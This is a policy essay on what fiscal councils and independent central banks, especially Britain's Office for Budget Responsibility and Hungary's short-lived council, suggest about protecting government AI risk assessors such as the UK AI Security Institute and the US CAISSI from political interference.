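# Fiscal councils and central bank independence as models for AI risk assessment bodies

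## What independence means for an official assessor

Fiscal councils and independent central banks are public bodies that do economic work finance ministries once did themselves. A fiscal council, such as the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), forecasts or judges the public finances but does not set taxes or spending. A central bank sets interest rates. In many countries the law makes it hard for ministers to silence these bodies, underfund them or sack their leaders. Since 2023 governments have also set up bodies to examine the dangers of advanced AI, but most of these lack comparable protection. Without it, ministers could more easily delay, soften or bury an unwelcome finding that a new AI model is dangerous.

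Bodies of this kind are AI assessors: they test AI models or judge their risks, without necessarily having power over the companies that make them. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which went by the name AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Much of its work is measurement. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, a minister's statement to Parliament, cited its finding that the length of the cyber tasks which leading models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The American counterpart is CAISSI, an office inside the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. Its mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists evaluations of the risks that models pose in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and voluntary agreements with the developers. ("Super Intelligence"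 is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.)

Both bodies exist by executive decision, and no act of Parliament or Congress prevented the changes made to them since. The UK's AI Security Institute used to sit in the science ministry, and its own site still calls it a directorate there, but its page on the government website places it in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The US body was founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the trade outlet MeriTalk notes that its name and mission statement both changed after the Trump administration took over.

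An Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the centre's findings could be altered or muted. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

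The UK offers a more encouraging but limited example. On 29 November 2026 AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose own office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems. But Burnham was calling for an international agreement on AI that same day, and the letter helped his case. Its quick release is therefore little evidence that his office would publish a letter that embarrassed him.

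### Reporting and deciding

An assessor reports its findings, and a decision-maker acts on them. People often confuse the two jobs when they discuss "independent" bodies. A fiscal council that expects a budget to miss the government's debt target can publish that judgement, but the finance minister can still go ahead with the budget. A central bank that expects inflation to rise can raise interest rates even if the finance minister objects.

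The OECD's *Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions*, a set of 22 recommendations, is the fullest official statement of what a fiscal council should be. It would keep councils out of policy-making altogether, to avoid even appearing to take sides, and it describes their influence as persuasive rather than coercive. A council influences the government through legislators, the press and voters.

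An official assessor needs independence to protect its advice, whereas a central bank needs it to protect its power to decide. A central bank can make decisions that ministers cannot quickly reverse, so a government that disagrees with it is in a dispute over power. A government can ignore its fiscal council's advice, so the only things worth attacking are the council's access to figures and its ability to make its findings heard. An assessor's independence is also easier to defend in a democracy, because elected politicians who create one keep all their decisions and give up only some control over what the public knows while they decide.

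AISI and CAISI are assessors, and an assessor may be free to say what it finds yet have no influence on what happens next. In 2026, the US administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and first delayed, then approved, OpenAI's GPT 5.6. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in these decisions. The Commerce Department formally blocked the Anthropic models after a struggle among people with influence over the president. Protecting an assessor's independence will not by itself give it influence over such decisions.

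Fiscal councils are therefore the closer model for AI assessors, but central banks have been studied more. Economists have spent decades scoring central banks' legal protections and comparing the scores with inflation, and politicians have spent as long testing those protections. The lessons about dismissal and funding apply fairly directly to an assessor, but the theory of why a government should hand over control of interest rates applies much less.

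A single mandate can combine assessment with advocacy. CAISI tests AI models, but it also has the task of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, according to its NIST page. The OECD's rule against policy roles would keep a fiscal council out of such work. An office that must argue abroad that American models need little regulation has a reason to hope that its own tests find nothing alarming.

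### Five protections

A government that dislikes an assessor's findings can usually suppress them without ordering a cover-up. Each protection in the table below guards against one of the quieter methods.

| Protection | What it consists of | Pressure it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory footing | An act of the legislature sets the body's existence, duties and powers | Abolition, renaming or redirection by a minister alone |
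| Tenure | The head serves a fixed term, and the law allows early removal only for stated causes such as misconduct | Dismissal for an unwelcome finding |
| Protected budget | The body's money follows a multi-year settlement or a procedure outside the minister's control | Starvation |
| Right of access | The body has a legal power to obtain the information that its assessments need | Withheld data |
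| Right of publication | The body has a legal power or duty to publish without anyone's permission | Suppression |

If a body is established by statute, a government that wants to abolish it must act openly and find the votes to repeal the law. Under the OECD principles, the law should also specify what kinds of report the body produces and who may request them, and the body should be free to start work on its own initiative. Without that freedom, a minister can keep the body in place but occupy it with harmless questions.

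A statute can still leave gaps in an assessor's protection, however. The OECD (2025) compared a bill for the Northern Ireland Fiscal Council with its own principles and judged the text well aligned with ten, partially aligned with four and poorly aligned with seven. The bill fell short on those seven even though the OECD praised its provisions on publication and access to information, two of the five protections. In Washington, there is a similar gap over funding for the AI centre. When a bill on the centre came before the House Science Committee, Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to write the centre into law, conceded that nobody could yet say how much money it needs (Roll Call, 2026).

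A fixed term protects an official only if the law also limits dismissal. If a minister can end a five-year term at will, five years is only the longest that the official can expect to stay. The OECD therefore asks that legislation set out both the length of the term and the grounds and procedure for dismissal, with a term that ideally runs across elections. The head of CAISSI had neither a fixed term nor protection from dismissal in April 2026, when, as ABC News reported, a new director lost the job within days of getting it.

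Cutting an assessor's budget is the least visible way to put pressure on it, since a minister can do so without mentioning any of its findings. The OECD recommends that governments publish a fiscal council's funding as a separate item, treat it as they treat the money for audit offices, and commit it for several years ahead. In slides on its reviews of existing councils, the OECD (2026) names stable, adequate resources as one of two key challenges.

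An official assessor also needs access to information. A finance ministry knows more about its own plans than any outsider, and the OECD principles note that this is true however well resourced a council is. They call for the law to guarantee full and timely access, including to the methods and assumptions behind official figures, and to set out any exceptions. Secrecy does not justify refusing access outright, because staff can hold security clearances. Private companies hold most of the information an AI assessor needs, so a right of access that bound only ministries would not cover it. CAISSI now relies on what developers agree to share.

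The right to publish protects against more than outright suppression. A minister who controls the release date can publish a report when other news will overshadow it, and one who controls the text can remove findings from the summary. The OECD recommends that release dates be fixed in advance and that councils publish in their own name, with their data and methodology, so that outsiders can check the summary against the analysis. Some confidentiality is compatible with this. The US Congressional Budget Office gives legislators cost estimates while they are drafting a proposal and keeps those estimates private only until the proposal becomes public. An AI assessor that finds a way to misuse a model could withhold the method on similar terms, provided that the law, not the minister, determines when it must be released.

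### An older scheme, built for bank supervisors

The best-known alternative to these five comes from the International Monetary Fund. In *Should Financial Sector Regulators Be Independent?*, Quintyn and Taylor (2004) distinguished four dimensions of independence for agencies that oversee banks. Regulatory independence is freedom to write the rules for banks, such as how much capital they must hold. Supervisory independence is freedom to inspect banks, punish them and withdraw their licences. Institutional independence means standing outside the executive and the legislature, with secure tenure, decisions by a commission of several experts, and openness about how those decisions are made. Budgetary independence limits how far funding can be used to put pressure on the agency.

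The last two dimensions overlap heavily with statutory footing, tenure and a protected budget. Quintyn and Taylor add that two separate branches or bodies of government should take part in any dismissal. They also consider funding a supervisor through fees on the industry. This frees it from politicians but risks making it depend on the banks, and the fees may dry up in a crisis, when the supervisor is busiest. Their remedy is to let the agency build up reserves.

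The first two dimensions mostly concern powers that an AI assessor does not have. AISI, for example, cannot write binding rules for AI companies or revoke a licence. The scheme has no separate heading for access to information, presumably because bank supervisors can already inspect banks, and it treats publication as one aspect of good governance. Access and publication deserve their own headings here because an AI assessor's only product is its findings.

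One of Quintyn and Taylor's observations about supervisors does apply to AI assessors. Supervisors do much of their work out of public view, so interference can be subtle, and it can come from the industry as easily as from politicians. Quintyn and Taylor draw on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that agencies tend to respond to the best-organised interest groups. A regulator free of ministers may drift towards the firms it oversees until it mistakes their interest for the public's. An AI assessor that needs the goodwill of a few companies to see their models at all is exposed to this risk. None of the five protections directly prevents it, although a legal right of access would make the assessor less dependent on that goodwill.

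Quintyn and Taylor argued mainly from crises. In Indonesia, supervisors had been reluctant to act against banks with ties to President Suharto's family before the crisis of 1997–98. In South Korea, the finance ministry itself oversaw non-bank lenders, and its supervision was weak while they took on excessive risk. Such cases show how interference does harm, but looking only at crises leaves out countries where dependent supervisors did well enough. Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020) wrote in *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?* that there was still no clear evidence that reforms to make supervisors more independent had made banks more stable. To find out, they assembled a record of reforms in 43 countries from 1999 to 2019. Bank of England staff have since concluded, in work summarised in Bank Underground's *Regulatory independence and financial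 stability* (2025), that independence matters for regulation and supervision as it does for monetary policy.

### Independence on paper, and independence to do what

Legal independence is the protection the law gives a body, and practical independence is how freely the body acts in fact. A central bank whose governor has a six-year term by law, but whose last four governors each left within a year, has a good deal of legal independence and little practical independence. AISI is closer to the opposite case. It publishes research steadily, but no statute protects it, so it can continue only as long as ministers are content to let it.

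The gap between legal and actual independence matters when measuring what protection achieves. Debelle and Fischer warned in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994) that the legal provisions behind most measures of independence do not necessarily translate into effective action. The studies they reviewed found that rich countries with more legal independence had lower inflation, but the pattern disappeared once poorer countries joined the sample. In that wider group, inflation was higher where governors lost or left their jobs more often, a cruder measure of independence but one based on practice. Quintyn and Taylor offer a reason. Where one person or party controls every branch of government, that person or party can freely withdraw a central bank's independence. The guarantee holds only if at least two actors with different preferences can each block a change.

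Independence also depends on what the body is free to decide. Goal independence is freedom to choose the aim, and instrument independence is freedom to choose how to reach it. Debelle and Fischer give the example of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, which at the time had only instrument independence, because its contract with the government set its goals but it chose how to meet them. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither. They argued that politicians should set the goal, because reducing inflation can deepen a recession and voters ought to have a say in that trade-off. Years later, in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, Debelle called this position "goal dependence" and recalled warning against a "cult" of central bank independence.

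For an assessor, the same division falls roughly between choosing what to study and deciding how to study it and what to report. Elected politicians can reasonably tell a body to study cyberattacks and biological weapons before, say, the effect of chatbots on schoolwork. The assessor should choose the tests, interpret the results and write the report. Some instructions fall between these roles. A minister who can tell the assessor to leave out one company's models is nominally setting a goal but in fact choosing the result. The OECD's provision for councils to do work on their own initiative guards against this, though it also gives them a little goal independence.

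### Why independence comes with accountability

A body that ministers cannot sack may still be wrong, be lazy or pursue an agenda that nobody voted for. Quintyn and Taylor report the fear that independent agencies amount to a "fourth branch of government". They think the fear is exaggerated but accept that it needs an answer. The usual answer is to make the body accountable to someone other than the minister whose policy it judges.

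In practice, a fiscal council answers mostly to the legislature. The OECD principles suggest that a council send its reports to parliament in time for the relevant debate, that its leaders take questions from the budget committee, and that the committee examine the council's budget and perhaps have a say in appointing and dismissing its head. Published methods let outside experts rerun the analysis and object if they find it flawed. The principles also ask for evaluation by outsiders, for example through a standing panel or a review by another country's council. Forecasts are easier to evaluate because the actual deficit is eventually known, so anyone can check whether past errors tended to favor the government, a pattern known as optimism bias.

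These duties protect the body as well as restrain it. A council with a published record of its mistakes is harder to dismiss as partisan, and a minister who attacks it has to address that record. The duties also give legislators something definite to enforce. ABC News reported that Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISSI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Congress had never passed a law requiring the centre to publish them.

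## The UK Office for Budget Responsibility

An act of Parliament has required the OBR to publish its findings since 2011. The act also gives the OBR a right of access to government information, and gives its leaders fixed terms that the chancellor of the exchequer, the UK's finance minister, cannot cut short alone. It does not protect the OBR's budget. Since the act took effect, ministers have announced a large package of tax cuts without asking for a forecast, the Treasury has kept information from the OBR, and the post of chair has been vacant for more than half a year. The OBR's history is therefore a good guide to how the protections the act does provide hold up under strain.

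### Why the Treasury gave up its forecasts

Until 2010 the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, made the official forecasts of growth and borrowing. A chancellor who wants to spend more or tax less benefits from an optimistic forecast, because higher predicted growth implies more tax revenue and makes the plan look affordable. In *OBR*, a blog post from the early days of the Office for Budget Responsibility, Conway recalled that the Treasury had often missed its forecasts and that Gordon Brown, chancellor from 1997 to 2007, had repeatedly borrowed more than promised.

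The UK had some fiscal safeguards before the OBR. According to the government's notes on the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, a 1975 law required the Treasury to publish economic forecasts, and a 1998 law had the state auditor examine the conventions and assumptions behind each Budget. The auditor could object to an assumption, but the Treasury still made the judgements that turned assumptions into a forecast. Early in 2010 Parliament went further and wrote targets for cutting the deficit into law. A new government took office that May, and the 2011 Act repealed the targets about a year after they became law.

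George Osborne set up the OBR without legislation within days of becoming chancellor. For almost a year its status was roughly that of Britain's AI Security Institute now, in that a minister had created it and a minister could have abolished it. The argument for handing it the forecast was that people could trust the forecasters' motives, which is a narrower promise than greater accuracy. The OBR's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2017) says people should be able to trust that the forecast reflects professional judgement and not "politically motivated wishful thinking", even when they disagree with it.

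### What the 2011 Act provides

The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* leaves the goals of budget policy to politicians. Section 1 requires the Treasury to write a Charter for Budget Responsibility, which sets out the Treasury's objectives and the "fiscal mandate", the rules by which it intends to meet them. The Charter takes effect once the House of Commons approves it. At present the main rule is that day-to-day spending must not exceed revenue in 2029–30, and a second rule requires debt to be falling as a share of the economy by that year. The OBR judges whether the government is likely to keep these rules but has no say in setting them.

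Section 4 of the Act gives the OBR the core duty to "examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances". As part of this duty, it must forecast the economy and the public finances at least twice a year. At least once a year, it must also assess whether the government is on course to meet its mandate, how accurate the OBR's earlier forecasts were, and whether the public finances are sustainable in the long run. Every report must state the main assumptions and risks. According to the government's notes on the Act, the OBR can also report on other matters within this duty on its own initiative, as the OECD principles recommend.

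Section 5 gives the OBR "complete discretion" over how it does this work, as long as it is objective, transparent and impartial. Section 6 lets the chancellor use the Charter to give the OBR guidance, particularly on the timing of forecasts, but forbids guidance on methods.

One large exception to the OBR's discretion is that it must take the government's policies into account and may not consider what any alternative policy would do. If the chancellor raises income tax, the OBR estimates the revenue, but it cannot publish an estimate for a wealth tax that the chancellor rejected, or for the opposition's plans. It can still study changes that are not policies, such as an ageing population. The restriction keeps the OBR out of party argument, but it also means that when the OBR finds that a plan misses the fiscal target, voters cannot learn from it which other plan would meet the target.

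Under section 8 of the Act, the OBR must publish every report it makes under its core duty, lay it before Parliament and send the Treasury a copy. Nothing in the Act lets the Treasury hold a report back, though it sees some reports early. It received the final text of the June 2026 forecast evaluation two working days before publication, under a standing agreement with the OBR.

Section 9 gives the OBR a right of access, at any reasonable time, to all information held by ministers or government departments that it reasonably needs. The OBR can also require officials to explain the information they provide. Other laws limit this right, so the OBR does not see the confidential records of individual taxpayers. The right does not extend to private companies, and the section sets no penalty for a department that does not comply.

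The Budget Responsibility Committee consists of a chair and two other members, and the Act makes them personally responsible for the forecasts. The chancellor appoints them for five years, and nobody can serve more than two terms. Parliament allowed shorter terms for two of the first members so that the seats would fall vacant at different times, which makes it harder for one chancellor to fill all three at once. The chancellor can dismiss a member only on listed grounds, including long absence, bankruptcy and misconduct. The last ground on the list covers anyone "otherwise unable, unfit or unwilling" to do the job, which a hostile minister might try to use against a member over a disagreement.

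The Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, provides the firmer protection. The chancellor needs its consent to appoint or dismiss any of the three. The committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) says that Osborne included this veto so that there would be "absolutely no doubt" about the body's independence.

Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing Labour Party, so this protection depends on backbench MPs being willing to defy their own chancellor. No chancellor has yet tried to dismiss a member, so the committee's veto over dismissals is untested.

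### A budget in the Treasury's hands

The Act gives the OBR's funding much weaker protection. The Treasury "may" pay the OBR whatever it considers appropriate, at times and on conditions of its choosing. The money comes out of the Treasury's own allocation, so the department whose plans the OBR judges also sets the OBR's budget.

In practice the Treasury has been fairly generous. A minister told MPs in December 2025 that the OBR's budget had grown by 45 per cent since 2021–22, according to Westminster Brief's *OBR*. The OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) gives the current budget as £6.372 million a year, fixed for the three years to 2027–28. An external reviewer had recommended a three-year settlement, which lets the OBR plan its staffing. Because the sum is fixed in cash terms, inflation will erode its value. The settlement is also only a Treasury promise, and the Act would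 not stop a later chancellor from breaking it.

If that happened, the OBR would have no right of appeal and would have to rely on complaints that embarrass the government. It could protest in its annual report, which the Treasury must lay before Parliament, and its leaders could complain to the committees that question them. An outside reviewer, whom the OBR's non-executive members must appoint at least once every five years, could also complain.

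Parliament had a stronger model available when it legislated for the OBR in 2011. The same Act covers the National Audit Office, which audits government spending. The Act left the OBR's budget to the Treasury, whereas a commission of MPs reviews the audit office's budget and presents it to the Commons, and the Treasury can only advise. The chief auditor serves a single ten-year term and can be removed early only by a vote of both Houses.

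### The mini-budget of September 2022

On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, chancellor in Liz Truss's new government, announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast. The Act required two forecasts a year but did not require one for each major announcement. Because the chancellor commissioned the forecasts, Kwarteng could bypass the OBR without having to block it from publishing one.

The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, interest rates on government bonds jumped, and the Bank of England bought bonds when pension funds came under strain. Within weeks the government had abandoned most of the tax cuts, and both Kwarteng and Truss were out of office. It is impossible to say how much of this the missing forecast caused, because investors also disliked the tax cuts and interest rates were rising around the world. But without a forecast, investors had to guess how much the government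 would need to borrow. In *The OBR*, a submission to MPs from the Resolution Foundation think tank, Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) argue that fiscal councils reduce what governments pay to borrow. The episode fits that claim, though governments willing to create a council may already be more careful borrowers.

The Labour government elected in 2024 passed the *Budget Responsibility Act 2024*, known as the "fiscal lock". Before a minister announces a fiscally significant measure to the Commons, the Treasury must now ask the OBR for a forecast that takes it into account. If the Treasury fails to ask, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and publish its own costing as soon as it reasonably can. The law exempts temporary emergency measures, such as pandemic relief.

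A measure or package counts as significant if it costs or saves at least 1 per cent of GDP in any year of the forecast. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Budget Responsibility Bill introduced into Parliament* (2024) put that at about £30 billion. Costs and savings count separately, so a government cannot avoid the threshold by pairing a large tax cut with an equally large spending cut. But the Charter sets the threshold, and the Treasury can propose a higher one after publishing a draft for 28 days. The Commons, where the government normally has a majority, would then have to approve it.

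Parallel Parliament's *Charter for Budget Responsibility Debate* (2026) records a Treasury minister telling MPs that the lock stops governments from sidelining the OBR. In Civil Service World's *New fiscal framework becomes law as MPs back Charter for Budget Responsibility*, Ben Zaranko, an economist at the Institute for Fiscal Studies, called it a "rather theatrical" way of promising not to hold another mini-budget. Zaranko has a point, because a government ready to break the rule could still make its announcement before the OBR produced its costing. But the Act did change something that mattered in 2022, because the OBR must now assess a very large measure even if the chancellor does not ask it to.

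### The spending pressures of March 2024

In March 2024 the OBR published its forecast for the last Budget before a general election. Much of government spending goes through departmental budgets, but the OBR cannot observe the pressure on them from outside, so it relies on the Treasury to say which departments are likely to overspend. When a new government took office in July and complained of unfunded commitments, the OBR reviewed its forecast. The review, published that October, found that the Treasury had known of spending pressures and had not disclosed them.

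The OBR's right of access was in force throughout. It entitles the OBR to obtain information and demand explanations, but the OBR could not request an estimate that it did not know the Treasury had made. Section 9 does not expressly require officials to volunteer what they know.

The new chancellor, Rachel Reeves, accepted all of the review's recommendations, according to a government press release in RegRadar's *Charter for Budget Responsibility approved by Parliament*. This commitment was easy to make because the findings embarrassed her predecessors, so it will be better tested when the Treasury holds figures that would embarrass the chancellor in office.

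Spending in 2024–25 exceeded the forecast by £64 billion, and the undisclosed pressures explain only part of that gap. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) attributes it mainly to persistent inflation, higher interest rates and the extra money that Reeves gave departments in the autumn of 2024. Some of that money presumably went on the pressures the Treasury had not disclosed.

### The Budget report that came out early

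An internal error damaged the OBR in November 2025. On the morning of Budget day, the 26th, its wrongly configured website let outsiders open its full report before Reeves had begun to speak. The OBR normally releases the report when the chancellor sits down.

Richard Hughes, the chair, apologised and asked the OBR's non-executive members to investigate, with help from the cyber security expert Ciaran Martin. Their report, which reached the Treasury and the Treasury Committee on 1 December, called the episode the worst failure in the OBR's history. A Treasury minister read from it in the Commons that day and called the early release a fundamental breach of the OBR's responsibility (Parallel Parliament, *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate*, 2025). Hughes resigned the same day, early in his second five-year term. The National Cyber Security Centre later confirmed the cause and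 found many more successful attempts at early access than the quick inquiry had. There was no sign that anyone at the OBR had caused the early release deliberately.

The rules on dismissal never came into play, because Hughes accepted the blame for a real mistake and chose to go.

The repair made the OBR slightly less separate from government. The OBR had run its own website since its early days, partly to demonstrate its independence, but with a budget of some £6 million it could not match the security of the government's central site. The Treasury released the March 2026 forecast on the central site on the OBR's behalf, under an agreed protocol. The OBR's duty to publish has not changed, but for that forecast the department it judges carried out the publication. A small AI assessor that holds dangerous test results would face a similar choice between guarding them itself and relying on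 its ministry's security.

A quieter dispute around the same Budget showed why the freedom to publish matters. In the weeks before a Budget, the OBR sends the Treasury successive versions of its "pre-measures" forecast, which shows where the public finances are heading before any new policy. That autumn the press speculated widely about these private drafts, and much of the speculation was wrong. The OBR kept silent until the Budget was out, and Hughes then wrote to the Treasury Committee to set out how the forecast had evolved. The OBR did not need the chancellor's permission to correct the public account of its own forecast, but it says that it does not want this to become standard practice because it needs some privacy while it works.

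### Almost seven months without a nominee

Hughes's departure also showed that, although the Treasury Committee can reject a chancellor's nominee, the Act sets no deadline for naming one. The Treasury opened recruitment on 20 February 2026, almost three months after the resignation, and interviewed candidates in May. On 23 June Reeves nominated Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London who had served on the Bank of England's interest-rate committee. The Treasury Committee questioned Haskel on 15 July and gave its consent that month.

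By then little time was left before the autumn Budget, because the chancellor has to give the OBR ten weeks' notice of a forecast and work had to start in August or September. A committee that turned Haskel down would have been blamed for leaving the OBR without a chair for that Budget. A late nomination weakens a veto because refusal becomes more disruptive as time runs out. According to a summary in Beyond the Vote (2026), the committee had three weeks' notice of the hearing, although it had earlier asked for four and a half months. It consented to the appointment but warned the Treasury that a future committee would be entitled to ignore any request for speed.

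Nobody has shown that the Treasury delayed on purpose, and the OBR's work did not obviously suffer. The two remaining members, David Miles and Tom Josephs, produced the March forecast on time, and under the Act a vacancy does not invalidate what the OBR does. They also reported that no minister, adviser or official had pressed them to change any analysis or conclusion during the year. This is their own account, but they gave it in a public document that officials across Whitehall would read.

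The arrangement was still fragile. Miles also needed reappointment, and the chancellor did not nominate him until 9 July. A chancellor who wanted a weaker OBR could let seats become vacant one by one without dismissing anyone or breaking a rule.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Conway reported that the OBR's growth forecast for the June 2010 Budget was off by 1.4 per cent a year later, slightly worse than the Treasury's average error of 1.3 per cent since 1990. This is weak evidence, because it compares one forecast, made just after a financial crisis, with twenty years of them. In 2023 the OBR published a fuller study of its first 27 forecasts. According to a Treasury answer to a parliamentary question, recorded by Parallel Parliament, the study found that the OBR was about as accurate as outside forecasters, and that its forecasts of growth and borrowing were typically more accurate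 than the Treasury's had been. This comparison is also rough, because the OBR was assessing its own forecasts and the two bodies had forecast different decades with different shocks.

The OBR's forecasting errors can be very large. The table compares three forecasts of government borrowing in 2024–25 with the actual figure of £152 billion, using numbers from the OBR's June 2026 evaluation.

| Forecast made in | Borrowing forecast | Too low by | Spending above forecast | Revenue compared with forecast |
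|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 (pandemic scenario) | £116bn | £36bn | £216bn | £180bn higher |
| March 2023 | £85bn | £66bn | £101bn | £35bn higher |
| March 2024 | £87bn | £65bn | £64bn | about the same |

The oldest forecast came closest on borrowing, but only by luck. The OBR did not foresee the post-pandemic inflation, which raised spending and tax revenue by huge amounts that largely cancelled out. The March 2024 forecast got revenue almost exactly right but missed borrowing by 2 per cent of GDP. Some of the error came from a change in policy. The OBR has to assume that the government will do what it has announced, and in the autumn of 2024 a different government chose to spend more.

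The OBR's July 2025 evaluation, quoted by the financial news service MNI, found that its forecasts tend to be too pessimistic about the near term and too optimistic about the medium term. On average they underestimated growth one year ahead by 0.4 percentage points and overestimated it further ahead, in one case by an average of 0.3 points. The government's fiscal rules apply to those later years, so the OBR's optimism has tended to help chancellors when it judges whether they meet the rules.

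Productivity, the amount that workers produce per hour, accounts for much of this. For most of its existence the OBR expected productivity growth to recover towards its pace before the 2008 financial crisis, but growth repeatedly fell short of its forecasts. In November 2025 it cut its forecast of underlying productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent a year. Over five years, growth that much slower leaves the economy about 1.5 per cent smaller.

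Outside forecasters, who had no political reason to favour the government, were also too optimistic over those fifteen years, which suggests that the OBR's optimism was not political. Independence removes a reason to bias a forecast, but it does not help forecasters foresee a war or explain why productivity stalled.

The law did ensure that the OBR's errors are public. Conservative Way Forward, a campaign group hostile to the OBR, based its attack largely on the OBR's own 2023 study. In its paper, the group complained that the annual evaluations looked only at the most immediate results. Since 2025, the evaluations have also covered forecasts made five years ahead.

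Critics on the left have argued that the OBR underestimates how much government spending boosts the economy, first over the cuts of 2010 and then over the increases of 2024. The OBR studied the earlier complaint in a series of evaluations and found limited evidence for it. It has begun to test the later one in the same way, and the first results suggest that its estimates were not too low. Those who disagree with these conclusions can check the OBR's working.

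### Whether the OBR has too much power

Most fiscal councils comment on the finance ministry's forecast or publish a rival one. According to the Treasury Committee, only the planning bureaus of Belgium and the Netherlands share the OBR's job of producing their national government's official forecast. The OBR is unusually hard to ignore because a British chancellor has no other official figures to cite, whereas a finance minister elsewhere can answer a critical council with the ministry's own. The chancellor can still disagree with the OBR, though Osborne promised that any chancellor who did so would explain why to Parliament. The government's commitment to use the forecast is in the Charter, which the Treasury writes, rather than in the Act.

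The arrangement has led to complaints that unelected forecasters now run the country. Under the fiscal rules, successive chancellors have planned to meet their targets with only a small margin, known as headroom. A small change in the OBR's view of productivity or interest rates can wipe out that headroom, and the chancellor then has to raise taxes or cut spending to restore it.

Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, argues that a fiscal rule tied to a five-year forecast feeds random noise into policy. Such a forecast will change unpredictably from one edition to the next, because the forecaster would already have included any predictable changes. Every six months, newspapers report either a "war chest" or a "black hole". Governments find it hard to cut running costs quickly, so they mostly adjust investment, and stopping and restarting building projects is wasteful. Davies concludes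 that budget policy has become worse since 2010. The mechanism is plausible, but the conclusion is harder to establish because the same years included a pandemic and an energy crisis.

Others object to the five-year horizon. The Labour MP Louise Haigh argued that it risks "entrenching decline" because the benefits of public investment often take more than five years to appear, according to *Made to be broken?* in City AM. Miles and Josephs replied in May 2026 that a ten-year forecast would be less credible and might not sway investors, according to City AM's *OBR chiefs warn jostling Labour MPs against fiscal rules change*.

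The Treasury Committee answered the OBR's critics in September 2026. In *Don’t shoot the messenger* (2026), the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, rejected the claim that the OBR has a stranglehold on ministers. She argued that forecasts matter so much because chancellors choose to operate on very thin margins. The committee opposed any fundamental change to the OBR's position, but it accepted part of the complaint about short horizons and recommended an additional ten-year forecast that would have no bearing on the fiscal rules. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee had reached a similar view in April. Its *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026) called talk of the OBR "policing" policy misguided, since the government is free to disagree with the OBR.

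The Lords committee also pointed to a flaw in the debt rule. Because the rule looks three years ahead on a rolling basis, a government can meet it by promising future action that never comes. The OBR generally has to include such promises in its forecast even if it doubts them, whereas a body with real control over policy would not.

The committees are right that the OBR's power comes from the Treasury's own choices. The Treasury wrote the rules, chose the margins and adopted the forecast as its own, and it can change all three without reducing the OBR's independence. The committees' answer is weaker on Davies's point about noise, which would persist under any rule that treats an uncertain forecast as pass or fail, although a wider margin would absorb more of it. The government has already made one change of the kind the Treasury can make. On the International Monetary Fund's advice, it had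 Parliament amend the 2011 Act so that the OBR assesses compliance with the fiscal rules once a year instead of twice. The OBR therefore published a full forecast in March 2026 without assessing compliance.

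## Fiscal councils in Hungary, Canada and across countries

Any British government with a majority in Parliament could abolish the OBR by passing another act. None has tried, but in 2010 Hungary's government closed the office of the country's fiscal council, less than two years after the Hungarian parliament had elected the council's members. Canada's budget office has survived since 2008 despite disputes over money, data and publication. In 2026, it could not issue new reports for seven weeks.

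### Hungary's first council

Hungary created its council after years of heavy borrowing and poor reporting. In 2006 its deficit reached nearly 10 per cent of GDP, the largest in the EU, and official forecasts were regularly too optimistic. In October 2008 investors stopped buying its bonds, and the government turned to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the EU for loans. The next month Parliament passed a Fiscal Responsibility Law, which created a three-member council chaired by the economist George Kopits. *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (Kopits 2011) describes the council's brief existence in detail, but Kopits lost the post of chair and is not a neutral source.

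On paper, Hungary's council had stronger protection than the OBR in several respects. The president, the central bank governor and the head of the State Audit Office each nominated one member, and Parliament elected all three unanimously in February 2009. Each had a single nine-year term, long enough to span two elections, and Parliament could remove them only for cause. Public institutions had two weeks to hand over any data the council needed, including confidential data. The council had its own staff and published its forecasts, cost estimates and methods on its website.

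The council's weak point was its funding, because it drew up its own budget request but Parliament decided how much it received. The law also lacked the support of the main opposition party, Fidesz, even though the vote on the council's members was unanimous.

The council started work early and criticised the Socialist government that had created it. When MPs proposed some 1,400 amendments to the 2010 budget, the council's staff picked out about 300, costed them in three days and found that most broke a rule against measures that add to the deficit. The Socialists also proposed to stop regular reports on the profits and losses of state-owned companies, during financial scandals in public transport. They dropped the idea after the council objected, but Fidesz later revived it and passed it into law.

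### How the government closed it

Fidesz, led by Viktor Orbán, won a two-thirds majority in the spring of 2010. The council criticised the new government's first budget but was hardly alarmist. MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010), a news agency report of 8 November, said the council could not see in enough detail how the government had derived its budget figures from its economic assumptions. The council still expected the deficit to fall. Kopits adds that it found the projections for later years "grossly optimistic" because they overestimated how much a flat income tax would boost the economy. It also objected that the government was unclear about what would happen to the private pension savings it was taking over.

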